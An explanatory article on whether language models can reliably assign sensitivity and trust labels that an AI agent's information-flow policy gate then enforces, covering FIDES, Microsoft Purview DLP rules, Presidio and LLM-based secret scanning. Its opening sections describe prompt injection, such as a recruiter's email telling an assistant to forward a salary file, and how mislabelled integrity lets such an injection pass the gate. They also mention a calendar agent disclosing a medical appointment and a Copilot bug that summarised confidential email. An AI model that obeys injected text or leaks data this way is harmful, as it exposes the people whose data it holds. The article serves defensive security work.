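# Can Language Models Be Trusted to Classify the Sensitivity of Data They Will Then Handle?

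## What a data label is and how an agent's security policy uses it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are software functions that read a file, search a mailbox or send a message. The model picks a tool, the surrounding program runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer. Whatever the model has read stays in its context, the text it uses to decide what to do next. Some developers now try to make agents safe by attaching labels to that data, which are tags that a security policy uses to allow or block actions. Language models increasingly write these labels.

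Suppose Nora, who runs human resources at a company, asks her AI assistant to work through her unanswered email. One message is from Lena, an outside recruiter, who asks what the company pays its engineers. The assistant opens the salary file, which only Nora and Omar, the finance director, may read. It then drafts a reply containing the figures and proposes to send it.

An assistant can leak private data without anyone being malicious. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that moves a work meeting because it clashes with a medical appointment, then tells the colleagues what the appointment is for. But Lena's email could also contain a line instructing the assistant to forward the salary file to another address. That would be prompt injection, in which someone places text in data so that a model reading it follows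 the text's author instead of its user. The model receives the email and any hidden command as one continuous string, with no syntax separating them.

### Two kinds of label and a gate

The salary file and the email pose different dangers, so they need different labels. A confidentiality label specifies who may learn the data, and an integrity label specifies whether its source may influence the agent's actions. The salary file is confidential and trustworthy, while Lena's email is hardly secret, but a stranger wrote it. Both kinds of label are much older than language models. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents, traces them to two classic models of computer security, Bell–LaPadula for confidentiality and Biba for integrity.

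A policy gate reads the labels and permits or refuses each action. It is ordinary deterministic code, so the same labels always produce the same decision. The whole system, which attaches labels to data, carries them along as data is combined, and checks them before each action, is called information-flow control.

The example here is FIDES, an agent planner that Costa, Köpf and colleagues built at Microsoft and described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one for integrity and one for confidentiality. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label can be equally simple (public or secret), but it is more useful as a set of permitted readers.

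When the agent combines data, it combines the labels by an operation called the join, written ⊔, which always moves towards more restriction. Permitted readers intersect: if Ann, Bob and Cem may read one document and Bob, Cem and Dee may read another, then {Ann, Bob, Cem} ⊔ {Bob, Cem, Dee} = {Bob, Cem}, and only those two may read anything derived from both. Trust falls to the lowest level present, so trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. In Nora's case the label on the assistant's context changes like this:

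| The assistant has read | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's request | trusted | everyone |
| and Lena's email | untrusted | Nora, Lena |
| and the salary file | untrusted | Nora |

The draft reply inherits the last row, even if the model took only one number from the file and nothing from the email. This rule is deliberately crude, because nobody has a dependable way to work out which inputs shaped a model's output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through language models an open problem and falls back on assuming that an output carries the labels of every input. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor outside the agent, extends this precaution to storage, so any location the agent writes to inherits the labels of everything it read beforehand. Otherwise the assistant could save the salaries to a scratch file and later read them back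 unlabelled. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) stores labels in the file system alongside the files for the same reason.

The gate then checks each tool call before it runs. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, state the two policies that FIDES relies on:

- **Trusted action:** permit the call if the agent decided on it in a trusted context.
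- **Permitted flow:** permit a call that sends data out only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers.

They require the first policy for consequential actions, and either of the two for tools that send data out. The reply to Lena fails both, because her email makes the context untrusted and she is not in the set {Nora}. So the gate blocks the message or asks Nora whether to send it. A note to Omar would also fail, because although he can open the salary file, he has no right to read Lena's email. If Nora had instead started a fresh session and told the assistant to send Lena the file, the call would go through, because only Nora's instruction and trusted data would have shaped the decision. The gate would treat the release as intentional, a deliberate relaxation that the literature calls declassification.

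An agent is not much use if reading one stranger's email blocks almost all of its later actions. FIDES partly avoids this problem by hiding untrusted text from the main model. When a tool returns such text, the planner stores it in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents, or ask a second, isolated model with no tools about them. Meanwhile, the main model's context stays trusted.

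Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary office, travel, banking and chat tasks and 36 injected tasks. Against a basic agent running on GPT-4o with no gate, 152 injections succeeded. Against FIDES with its gate off, 21 succeeded, and with the gate on, none succeeded against any planner.

The zero is accurate, but it depends on where the labels came from. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers added them. For integrity, they marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targets it. Because they already knew where the attacks were, the experiment measures how well the gate works when the labels miss no attack. It doesn't measure how often a labeler without that knowledge would get the labels right. Kolluri and colleagues state explicitly that the guarantee holds "when data is appropriately labeled" and the policies are specified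 correctly.

### Where labels come from

A labeler is whatever assigns the label. The obvious labeler for the salary file is Nora, who could mark it "Confidential" when she saves it. She knows things that the file's text may not reveal, for instance that the figures become public next week. Office software generally keeps a label that a person applied by hand, as Microsoft's automatic labelling does by default.

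Metadata about the source can also supply a label, without anybody reading the content. FIDES treats an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. A file's access-control list, which names the people or roles allowed to receive it, serves the same purpose. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a version for the code-hosting site GitHub that labels everything from a public repository public and untrusted, and everything from a private one private and trusted. In *Kairos*, the operator assigns sensitivity levels to locations and parties in advance. Doshi and colleagues propose that each tool's server declare labels for the data it returns, though an agent that picks up tools on an open market would need some reason to believe those declarations. Metadata is easy to obtain and hard for an outsider to alter, but it is coarse. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email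 may have reached people who are not on its address line, and a private repository can easily contain text that someone pasted in from a stranger.

Rules check the content only for patterns, such as a string of digits shaped like a payment card number, while a language model classifies the content by its meaning. In August 2026 Google (2026) opened a beta in which its Gemini models label files in Google Drive, following an administrator's plain-language instructions. Google presents this partly as a way to stop agents from acting on sensitive data by themselves. Research prototypes also use models to assign labels. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) replaces a human annotator with a language model and leaves the rest of the pipeline unchanged, and *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) has a model label the agent's tools. In that paper's example, a tool that reads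 notes gets the tag "unfiltered" because no trusted party has reviewed the notes' contents.

Products combine these labelers and rank them. In Drive, according to Google's documentation, a label applied by a user or a data-protection rule outranks one applied by a model, and a default value comes last. When a user accepts Gemini's suggestion, Drive records the label as the user's own, even though the model suggested it and the user may have accepted it without reading carefully. The model then no longer revises the label.

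### Why people turn to models

Most organisations cannot rely on their existing labels because they have few, though estimates of how few differ widely. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Risks Start with Poor Data Visibility* (2026) reports that one organisation in ten has no sensitivity labels on its unstructured data, such as documents, emails and chats. Varonis' *State of Data Security* (2025) reports that only one company in ten has labelled files. The two may be counting different things, since a company can have a labelling scheme but apply it to hardly any of its files. Both sources also have commercial interests in the subject. Varonis sells data security, and the security company Thales paid for the alliance's survey of 210 IT and security professionals and helped write the questions, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *Unstructured Data Surges as Enterprises Struggle to Maintain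 Visibility and Security* (2026) discloses.

Much of the appeal of using a language model to label data is that it takes less work to set up. Google's older method trains a custom model on an organisation's own files, and staff must first label at least 100 examples for every option. A scheme with three sensitivity tiers, such as public, internal and confidential, therefore needs at least 300 hand-labelled files before training starts. With Gemini, staff write a page of instructions instead. In the alliance's survey, 37% of respondents planned to use AI for classification and labelling.

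Integrity labels are even harder to obtain, because few office workers have ever had to think about them. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found none that let users label data as trusted or untrusted. They attribute this both to the effort of labeling and to the fact that users don't think about their data in terms of provenance. According to Doshi and colleagues, builders must choose between labels that take a lot of work to produce by hand and labels that rest on unreliable inference.

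When data has no label, the gate has to assume one. Microsoft ships an experimental version of FIDES in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, which treats the output of an unannotated tool as untrusted and public. Microsoft describes this as failing closed, which is correct for integrity. But "public" is the least restrictive confidentiality label, so a salary file that arrived through an unannotated tool could leave through any other tool that checks only confidentiality.

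### Two ways for a label to be wrong

Suppose Nora's folder holds ten files, four of them confidential: the salary file, two contracts and a doctor's note. A labeler flags five files as confidential: the two contracts, the doctor's note, a canteen menu and a press release.

Recall is the share of sensitive items that the labeler catches, here three of four, or 75%. The miss rate is the remaining 25%, here the salary file. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually sensitive, here three of five, or 60%. The same measures apply to integrity, with untrusted items as the ones to catch. Plain accuracy is a poor guide because a labeler that labeled every file public would get six of the ten right but expose all four sensitive files.

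Precision also depends on how rare the sensitive items are. The labeler above wrongly flagged two of six harmless files. With the same error rates on 10,000 files, 100 of them confidential, it would catch 75 of the confidential files and wrongly flag 3,300 harmless ones, for a precision of about 2%.

How accurate a classifier must be depends on its use. Google tells administrators that a custom model scoring above 80% recall has "high accuracy" and is ready to classify files. That may be enough for sorting an archive. But at exactly 80% recall on the "Confidential" option, one confidential file in five gets another label or none, and a downstream gate would apply the rules for that other label or for unlabeled files.

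A miss makes a label too loose. If the labeler marks the salary file as public, the permitted readers of the assistant's context become everyone ∩ {Nora, Lena}, which is {Nora, Lena}. Lena is now in the set, so the gate lets the assistant send her the salaries. A loose integrity label can do more damage. Suppose the labeler marks the salary file correctly but marks Lena's email as trusted. The whole context then counts as trusted, which satisfies the trusted-action policy. A sending tool needs to pass only one of the two policies, so the message goes out despite the correct confidentiality label. A gate that required both would stop the message, but it would also stop Nora when she means to share something.

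A false alarm makes a label too strict, which blocks work. For example, if the labeler has marked a blank application form confidential, the assistant stalls when Lena asks for it. Because labels only get stricter as they combine, one such mistake restricts everything the agent does afterwards in that context. The AgentDojo results give a rough indication of how much restriction reduces task completion, even without an attacker. With the gate on, the basic agent's completion rate on banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and that of FIDES fell from 65% to 52.5%.

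Sending blocked cases to a human is only a limited safeguard. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve roughly 93% of permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts pile up. A labeler that is too strict may therefore also lead to leaks, because people who see too many prompts may approve one they should have refused.

The gate cannot detect either error, because it only compares sets and levels and enforces a wrong label just as it would a right one. Microsoft argues that information-flow control gives real guarantees because the gate uses labels "that an attacker can't manipulate" and does not depend on the model's judgement. Labels drawn from file permissions largely meet both conditions. But when a language model reads Lena's email to decide whether the email can be trusted, Lena has written the labeler's input, and the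 gate's decision again depends on a model's judgement. The strength of the guarantee then depends on how often that judgement is right, and whether it stays right when someone is trying to make it wrong.

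## How rule-based data loss prevention finds sensitive data

Long before language models could label data, data loss prevention (DLP) tools were finding sensitive data and stopping it from leaving organisations. These tools traditionally follow rules that someone wrote in advance, and those rules are the baseline for judging a language model in the same job. Microsoft Purview, the data-protection suite for Microsoft's office software, is a good example because Microsoft publishes many of its rules in full.

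### Patterns, checksums and keywords

The basic tool is the regular expression, or regex, a pattern used to find matching text in a string. The regex `\d{6}` matches six digits in a row, including six digits within a longer number. Microsoft's *Implement Exact Data Match for precise matching* therefore recommends `\b\d{6}\b`, which requires a word boundary at each end so it doesn't match inside a longer run of digits.

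Regexes can match too little or too much. Microsoft's *Common usage scenarios for sensitive information types* gives an example of each at a fictional company. Some employees write card numbers with slashes, as in 4111/1111/1111/1111, and the built-in card rule misses them because it doesn't allow for slashes. A rule for Australian company numbers keeps matching the phone numbers in email signatures.

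A checksum removes some of the false alarms. Payment card numbers have one built in, the Luhn checksum, which exists to catch typing errors. Take 4111 1111 1111 1111, a standard test number:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. Here that means the 4, which becomes 8, and seven of the 1s, which become 2s.
2. If doubling produces a two-digit number, subtract 9 from it. That doesn't happen here.
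3. Add up all the digits, doubled and undoubled: 8 + (7 × 2) + (8 × 1) = 30.
4. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10, so this one passes.

Changing the last digit to 2 would make the total 31, so the number would fail. Whatever the first fifteen digits are, exactly one final digit brings the total to a multiple of 10, so a random string of digits passes one time in ten. If a courier gave 10,000 parcels random sixteen-digit numbers, about 1,000 would pass. The checksum cuts false alarms by a factor of ten, but a number can pass even if no bank ever issued it.

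Purview's credit card rule checks both the number and the text around it. According to Microsoft's *Credit card number*, 14 to 19 digits that fit the card pattern and pass the Luhn check count as a low-confidence match. A card-related keyword or an expiry date within 300 characters raises the match to high confidence. The rule ignores reserved test numbers, so an administrator who tests it with 4111 1111 1111 1111 may see no match.

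The broad keyword list includes "mc", "discover", "transaction number" and "reference number", so a parcel number that fits the card pattern and passes the checksum is classified as a card number with high confidence if "reference number" appears near it in an email. The rule can also miss real card numbers. In a large spreadsheet, the keyword may be in a column heading, more than 300 characters from most of the numbers below it. Microsoft suggests accepting the keyword anywhere in the document, which catches these numbers but also produces more false matches.

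Rules that search for the word "confidential" flag every email with that word in the legal disclaimer at the bottom. An administrator can set the rule to ignore the word when it appears between "contain information that is" and "and legally privileged", but this exception can stop working if somebody rewrites the disclaimer.

### Known records and known forms

An organisation that has a list of its sensitive records can search for those records instead of anything in the same format. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes how. The organisation prepares a table of up to 100 million rows, with details such as each employee's social security number, name and date of birth. It mixes a random value (a salt) into the data, turns each entry into a scrambled code that is hard to reverse (a hash), and uploads only the hashes.

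When Purview scans a document, it first uses an ordinary pattern to find candidates, such as anything formatted like a social security number. It then hashes each candidate and compares the hash with the table. If there is a match, Purview looks nearby for the employee's name or date of birth, and each one raises the confidence of the match.

This removes most coincidental matches, because a random nine-digit number rarely belongs to an employee. But Purview only looks up numbers that the first pattern catches. A pattern that is too loose can also cause misses. Microsoft warns that if the pattern matches all full names or all street addresses, there can be so many candidates that the lookup times out. Nora could use exact matching to find her colleagues' social security numbers. A salary of 64,000 would be a poor search target because round numbers are so common, but finding it near a social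 security number could support the match.

Document fingerprinting recognises a standard form, such as a company's job application. The company uploads a blank copy to Microsoft Purview, which records its pattern of words. Purview then flags outgoing documents that contain the same pattern, as Microsoft's *Detect sensitive information documents using Document Fingerprinting* describes. Completed copies match because they still contain the form's printed text.

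Document fingerprinting doesn't work on password-protected files, image-only files or files over 4 MB. The template also needs at least 256 characters, according to Microsoft's *Implement document fingerprinting*, because a shorter one has too few word patterns to match reliably. By default, a document must contain all of the form's text to match, but an administrator can lower the requirement to between 30% and 90%. A lower threshold catches more edited copies but raises more false alarms. At any threshold, the method misses sensitive answers that someone copies into an email without the form's text.

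### From a match to a label

Purview turns matches into labels in two ways. In Word or Outlook, a rule can apply or recommend a label while a person is writing, and the person can reject it. A background policy labels stored files and email in transit without user review. Microsoft's *Automatically label sensitive assets* advises that rules in Word or Outlook can act on weaker evidence because users can correct them, while background policies should generally use rules with higher certainty. Background labeling therefore gives up some recall to gain precision.

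An administrator has to run a background policy in simulation before it can label anything. The simulation lists the files the policy would have labelled, so false alarms are easy to find, but it helps much less with misses because the administrator would already have to know which files should be on the list.

A label can also come from a source file. When Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, writes a new document from labelled files, the document inherits the highest-priority label among them. In *Copilot Created the Document*, Kusenberg (2026) tested this with invented data about a company acquisition. He asked Copilot to turn a "Highly Confidential" conversation into a Word report, and the report had the same label even though he hadn't asked for one. He calls this "classification by provenance, not a fresh judgement of the content".

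Inheritance resembles the join in FIDES, but a single ranking of labels loses information that a set of permitted readers keeps. Suppose Copilot combines a file labelled "HR only" with one labelled "Finance only". Intersecting the sets of readers would leave only people who belong to both departments. With a ranking, only the higher-ranked label is kept, so if that is "Finance only", the whole finance department may be able to read material from HR.

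Inheritance also fails when Copilot can't detect a label on the source. According to Microsoft, a label on a team or site doesn't pass to the items inside it, and Copilot doesn't recognise labels on Teams chats or on data from external plugins. Microsoft's *Define Sensitivity Label Inheritance Requirements for AI Outputs* warns that, without inheritance, people can use an agent to restate sensitive content in a form that evades DLP policies.

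What happens when a file already has a label depends on where the new one comes from:

| Existing label | Rule in an Office app | Background policy | Inheritance through Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower priority, applied by a person | stays | stays, unless an administrator allows replacement | gives way |
| Lower priority, automatic or default | gives way, with an exception for some sublabels | gives way | gives way |
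| Higher priority, from any source | stays | stays | stays |

So none of these mechanisms replaces a label with a less sensitive one, but since April 2026 a background policy can remove a label altogether. Microsoft's *Override manually applied labels and Remove labels with Auto-labeling* (2026) announced that administrators could set policies to remove a label from stored files that no longer meet the policy's conditions. The feature is off by default. One sentence in the main documentation still states that a policy never removes a label, though later passages explain how to make one do so. Microsoft notes that removing a label also removes any encryption that came with it. If removal is on, an edit that only changes a card number to a format the rule doesn't recognise could cause the file to lose a correct label and its encryption.

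### When a correct label goes unenforced

Customers first reported on 21 January 2026 that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, despite DLP policies that should have excluded them. Microsoft confirmed the problem. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's advisory of 3 February, which attributes it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders "even though confidential labels are set in place". A fix was rolling out by 10 February. When the site's author then asked Copilot about a labelled test email on a made-up "Project Bunny", Copilot replied that it could find a reference but couldn't disclose the content.

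A Microsoft spokesperson told ITPro that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). That is plausible, since the messages were in the users' own folders. But the policy was meant to keep those messages away from the AI, and it failed. An assistant that could also send email might have passed the contents on.

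The labels in this incident were correct, but the software that should have acted on them failed, so a better labeler would not have helped and measuring labeling accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Enforcement can also be missing by design. The Copilot block did not cover Office files in every storage location before a change scheduled for April 2026 (Microsoft, *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, 2026). *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) warns administrators that a file can be labeled "Highly Confidential" while no Copilot rule applies to that label.

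### Presidio and the problem of names

People's names are sensitive in many documents, but no regex can describe them. A rule that matched any two capitalised words would also catch job titles, companies and towns. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding and removing personal data, therefore combines patterns with named-entity recognition. Named-entity recognition uses a trained model, much smaller than a chatbot's, to mark words that refer to people, places or organisations.

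Presidio first passes the text to spaCy, a language-processing library that splits it into words, analyses the grammar and marks the names. Pattern recognisers look for items such as email addresses and phone numbers, using checksums and nearby words to check whether a match is real. Presidio outputs a list of text spans, each with a type, such as person or phone number, and a confidence score. It discards spans that score below a chosen threshold, and a separate component can replace the rest with placeholders.

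Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, compared four designs for removing personal data from a prompt before it reaches a language model. They generated 100 artificial resumes containing 900 pieces of personal data to remove and 600 business terms to keep, such as skills and employers. One design used only regexes and another used Presidio. A hybrid used Presidio for names and regexes for everything else. A fast hybrid replaced Presidio with only spaCy's name-finding component.

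| Design | Recall on personal data | Business terms wrongly removed | Median time per resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regex | 88.9% | 0 of 600 | 0.20 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 0 of 600 | 37.59 ms |
| Hybrid | 100% | 0 of 600 | 30.23 ms |
| Fast hybrid | 100% | 0 of 600 | 13.48 ms |

The recall figures reflect the contents of the resumes more than the ability of the tools. In every resume, the regex design found eight of the nine scored items and missed only the name of the applicant's referee, so its recall was 88.9%. It caught the applicant's own name only because all four designs received that name in advance and searched for it. Without this help, the regexes would have missed three of the nine items and scored 66.7%.

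The perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the name-finding model had to find only five different names, all in one fixed layout. Every design already knew the applicant's name, and the researchers drew all the referees' names from a list of five. Yashwant and colleagues expect all four designs to miss some personal data in messy real text.

The researchers also had to keep the model from removing business terms. SpaCy mistook the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person's name, so they wrote a list of words that cancel a match. They say each new project would need its own list.

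The timing result is more likely to carry over. Even Presidio added only 0.41% to the median language model call, which took 9,120 ms. Presidio takes about five seconds to load, but a service that keeps running loads it only once. An agent that already waits seconds for its language model has little reason to skip name detection to save time.

### What rules do well, and what they miss

Rules have advantages as labelers for a policy gate. A rule always gives the same result on the same text, so an administrator can reproduce a mistake and check that a correction works. An auditor can read the card rule's pattern, checksum and keyword list and see exactly why it fired. Rules are also fast, at a fifth of a millisecond per resume for the regex design. Arguments in the text don't affect them, so a paragraph in Lena's email arguing that salary data is public would not change what a regex for card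 numbers matches. Changing the format of the data can still defeat a rule, as the slashes did.

Presidio has each advantage to a slightly lesser degree. It should give the same output for the same text unless someone changes its model, but an auditor can't read the model to find out why it labeled "jack" as a person.

The main weakness of rules is that they recognise form, and much sensitive content has no fixed form. If Nora's salary file includes social security numbers, a rule can find them and label the file. If it lists only names and yearly pay, Presidio may flag the names, but it would also flag the names in the staff phone list. An email from Omar saying that the company will close its Leeds office in March might contain no identifier, keyword or standard form, yet be the most sensitive message in the mailbox. For what Microsoft calls "complex content", its guide to reducing false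 alarms goes beyond patterns and exact matching to trainable classifiers, which learn from example documents.

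## Finding passwords and keys: scanners and language models

In software, a secret is a password, key or token that gives access to a system. An agent that reads code, logs or email will come across secrets, and each one needs a strict confidentiality label because anyone who learns it can use it. Some secrets have a fixed format that a rule can match, but others look like ordinary words and can be recognized only from the surrounding text.

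### Keys with a format and passwords without one

GitHub's *Clearer names for secret scanning detector types* (2026) separates provider secrets, which a particular service issues, from generic secrets, which belong to no provider. A provider can choose an easily recognised format. For example, the payment company Stripe starts its live secret keys with `sk_live_`, so a short regex finds them. Some generic secrets also have a recognisable structure, such as the standard header line of a private key, and GitHub uses patterns to detect those too.

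Passwords have no such structure. Suppose Omar emails Nora: "The payroll login is still harbour2019, please change it." Any regex loose enough to match "harbour2019" would also match many usernames and product codes.

Scanners partly make up for this with entropy, a measure of how varied a string's characters are. If a character makes up a share p of the string, it contributes −log₂ p bits, and the entropy is the average over all the characters. A string of n characters can score at most log₂ n, reached when no character repeats. The scanner in *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) looks for values that score at least 3.5. No password shorter than 12 characters can score that high, and "harbour2019" scores about 3.3. But the harmless 40-digit IDs that the version-control program Git gives to saved changes usually score above 3.5.

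### Scanners without a language model

*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) compared nine scanners on SecretBench, a collection of 818 public code repositories. SecretBench contains 97,479 possible secrets, picked out using 761 regexes. Manual checks found that 15,084 of them were real.

No scanner did well on both measures. GitHub's had the highest precision, at 75%, but its recall was not among the top three, where the lowest score was 52%. The open-source scanner Gitleaks had the highest recall, at 88%, but its precision was only 46%. Basak and colleagues attributed the false alarms to overly general regexes and poor entropy checks, and the missed secrets to faulty regexes, missing rules and skipped file types. They counted every report outside the benchmark as false, so a scanner's measured precision fell if it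 found a real secret that the 761 regexes had missed.

Those scanners have changed since, and results also depend heavily on the test. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026), one scanner had the worst precision of three on artificial examples. On 292,527 lines of real code, it raised the fewest alerts, with 0.034 per thousand lines against 0.208 for Gitleaks and 0.233 for TruffleHog, another open-source scanner. But the first scanner's ten alerts were all false, including six for a web address in the documentation with "[username]" and "[password]" as placeholders.

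### A pattern proposes and a model judges

A person can see at once that "[password]" is a placeholder, and a language model often can too. Many newer systems therefore work in stages:

1. A loose pattern scans all the text and proposes candidates.
2. A language model reads each candidate in context and judges whether it is a real secret.
3. Where possible, software tries the candidate on the service it belongs to, to see whether it still works.

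For the judging stage, GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* recommends showing the model how the code uses the value. A value that the code later passes into an authentication header or a database connection is probably a real secret. GitHub says most false alarms can be resolved by looking at a single file. A private key stored in its own file is an exception, because there is no code around it. *Argus* (2025), a detection system that treats regex matches as evidence for a model to weigh, also checks where the rest of the project refers to such a file.

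GitHub's *How we accelerated Secret Protection engineering with Copilot* explains that the live check shows which secrets are active and need immediate attention. But there is no public service to try "harbour2019" on, and Gorijala warns that live checks leave log entries with the provider and can trigger security alerts. A string that fails the check can still be harmful, since an expired password like "harbour2019" is a good clue to its replacement.

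Leaving out the proposal stage can produce strange results. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) gave three small open models whole files and asked them to find security problems. Among other false alarms, the models reported `calendar.MONDAY`, a constant in Python's standard library, as a hard-coded secret.

### How accurately models judge candidates

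In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) tested the judging stage on SecretBench. They gave the models each candidate with a 200-character window of surrounding code. The test set had 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings, all of them regex matches. The best model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model fine-tuned (trained further) on 24,000 labelled examples. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, was 0.985, compared with 0.41 without fine-tuning or examples in the prompt.

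*Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to issue reports, where developers describe bugs and often paste in logs or commands. Regexes alone had a precision of 6.8%. The researchers also tried a fine-tuned model on 1,489 reports from 178 repositories. The reports contained only 30 secrets.

| Test | Share that are secrets | Model | Precision | Recall |
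|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 50% | GPT-4o with a few examples | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| Source code | 50% | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 99.7% | 97.5% |
| Issue reports | 11% | GPT-4o with a few examples | 70.5% | 92.9% |
| Issue reports | 11% | Qwen-7B, fine-tuned | 94.8% | 94.1% |
| Issue reports, 178 repositories | 2% | fine-tuned model | 51.0% | 86.7% |

The source-code result is weak evidence about passwords like Omar's, because private keys, API keys and authentication tokens make up 92% of the real secrets in SecretBench, and passwords only 1%. SecretBench's 15,084 real secrets also include only 4,457 distinct strings. If copies of the same secret ended up in both the training and test data, the fine-tuned models' scores are too high.

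Some of the errors are disagreements about what counts as a secret. Llama 3.1 8B missed 37 secrets, but several were public keys that SecretBench labels as sensitive and the researchers' definition excludes. In the issue reports, human annotators marked the password "airflow" as a secret, while the model treated it as the well-known default for the program Airflow. Both labels are reasonable, because the answer depends on whether anyone still uses the default. Neither research team tried the secrets on live services, for legal and ethical reasons, so their labels record human judgement.

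### What happens when secrets are rare

The last row of the table has the lowest precision partly because it has the fewest secrets. If b is the share of items that are secrets, r the recall and f the share of harmless items wrongly flagged, then

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

Take a model with 98.5% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, and give it 200,000 strings:

| Share that are secrets | Secrets caught | False alarms | Precision |
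|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98,500 | 1,500 | 98.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,970 | 2,970 | about 40% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 197 | 2,997 | about 6% |

The model performs equally well in every row. A balanced test, like the one for source code, has too few harmless strings per secret to reveal the problem.

The fine-tuned Llama did better than this example, with only 4 false alarms on 1,500 harmless strings. At those rates, its precision would be about 27% if one string in 1,000 were a secret. But four false alarms are too few for a reliable estimate. Eight would have lowered the precision to about 15%.

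In the trial on 178 repositories, the model caught 26 of the 30 secrets and wrongly flagged 25 harmless reports, a precision of 51%. At Qwen-7B's error rates from the main test, precision would have been about 75%, so the rarity of secrets explains much, but not all, of the drop. The model's false-alarm rate also rose, from 0.6% on the main test to 1.7% on the new repositories. Ahmed and colleagues' abstract reports an F1 of 81.6% for this trial, but that figure averages the scores for secrets and harmless reports. For secrets alone, F1 was 64.2%.

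If a regex scan runs first and the model checks only the matches, the model has far fewer chances to raise a false alarm, which is a strong argument for this order. About one in six of SecretBench's regex matches is a real secret, a far higher share than among all the strings in a codebase.

### Secrets that the pattern never proposes

However, the model never receives the secrets that the pattern misses, so the system's overall recall is the product of the two stages' recalls. If the pattern matches 88% of the secrets and the model correctly identifies 97.5% of those, the system catches about 86%. Rahman and colleagues' recall of 97.5% covers only the model's stage, since every secret in their test had already matched a regex.

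Ahmed and colleagues checked for this problem by reading 500 random issue reports, including some that no regex had flagged, and found no missed secrets. A sample of this size can't rule out missed secrets in up to about 0.6% of reports. Only 2% of reports in the 178 repositories contained a known secret, so missed secrets in another 0.6% would still matter.

Gorijala's September 2026 study suggests that patterns can miss far more in other settings. A security review of one organisation found 113 web applications sending live credentials to visitors' browsers. Often the source code held only a placeholder, and an automated build step inserted the real value later. Some developers had encrypted the credentials but left the decryption key in the same file, in one case three lines away.

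Gorijala compiled a list of 194 credentials from these applications and ran nine scanners on the code that browsers received. TruffleHog was the best of the static scanners, which look for patterns in files, and found 71 (36.6%). SecretSifter, which Gorijala developed, found 151 (77.8%). The other eight found nothing that SecretSifter had missed, so all nine missed the remaining 43 credentials. SecretFinder found 63 but raised 1,402 false alarms, largely because build tools fill their output with random-looking identifiers.

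These figures need caution because they come from one organisation, favour the author's own tool and contain two inconsistencies. Gorijala gave four static scanners an extra rule that matches any 32-digit hexadecimal string, yet the results show all four missing all 54 keys in that format. A breakdown by type also credits SecretSifter with 189 credentials instead of 151. Gorijala explains that some credentials have more than one type, but the totals for the types add up to exactly 194, so no credential can have been counted twice. The static scanners may therefore have done better than their scores suggest, and fewer than 43 credentials may have escaped every scanner.

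The results also include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which found 166 of the 194 credentials, or 85.6%. This is only a reference figure, because the model helped build the answer key. It searched the code first, then people reviewed its findings and added credentials it had missed. Only those additions could lower its score, so a secret that both it and the analysts missed would not count against it. Gorijala therefore does not rank it with the scanners. The study reports that all the scanners missed 27 credentials, but that figure leaves out 16 others that Claude found and no scanner did.

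The check of that answer key is more informative about newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 applied the same criteria to 247 candidates that Claude had classified as secrets, and agreed on 207. So two leading 2026 models disagreed on about one candidate in six, even though both could see the candidate and its context.

Agents add places where a secret can appear. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. A skill can contain a password in its plain-English instructions, or print one while running, which puts it into the model's context. According to the study, existing detectors don't cover these routes. A label based only on a scan of the stored code would miss a password that first appears in a tool's output.

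### GitHub's experience with password detection

GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* describes using language models to find passwords on a large scale. The first version used GPT-3.5-Turbo and did reasonably well on GitHub's test cases, but it failed "spectacularly" in some customers' repositories, which contained unfamiliar file types. Asking the model the same question several times made its answers more consistent but barely changed precision. Having the larger GPT-4 confirm each finding improved precision without reducing recall, but required more computing power.

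GitHub also stopped scanning code files with "test", "mock" or "spec" in their path, partly because it expected them never to contain credentials. This saves money, but a real password in a test file would go unnoticed. After all the changes, false alarms fell by up to 94% in some organisations, with "very few" real passwords missed.

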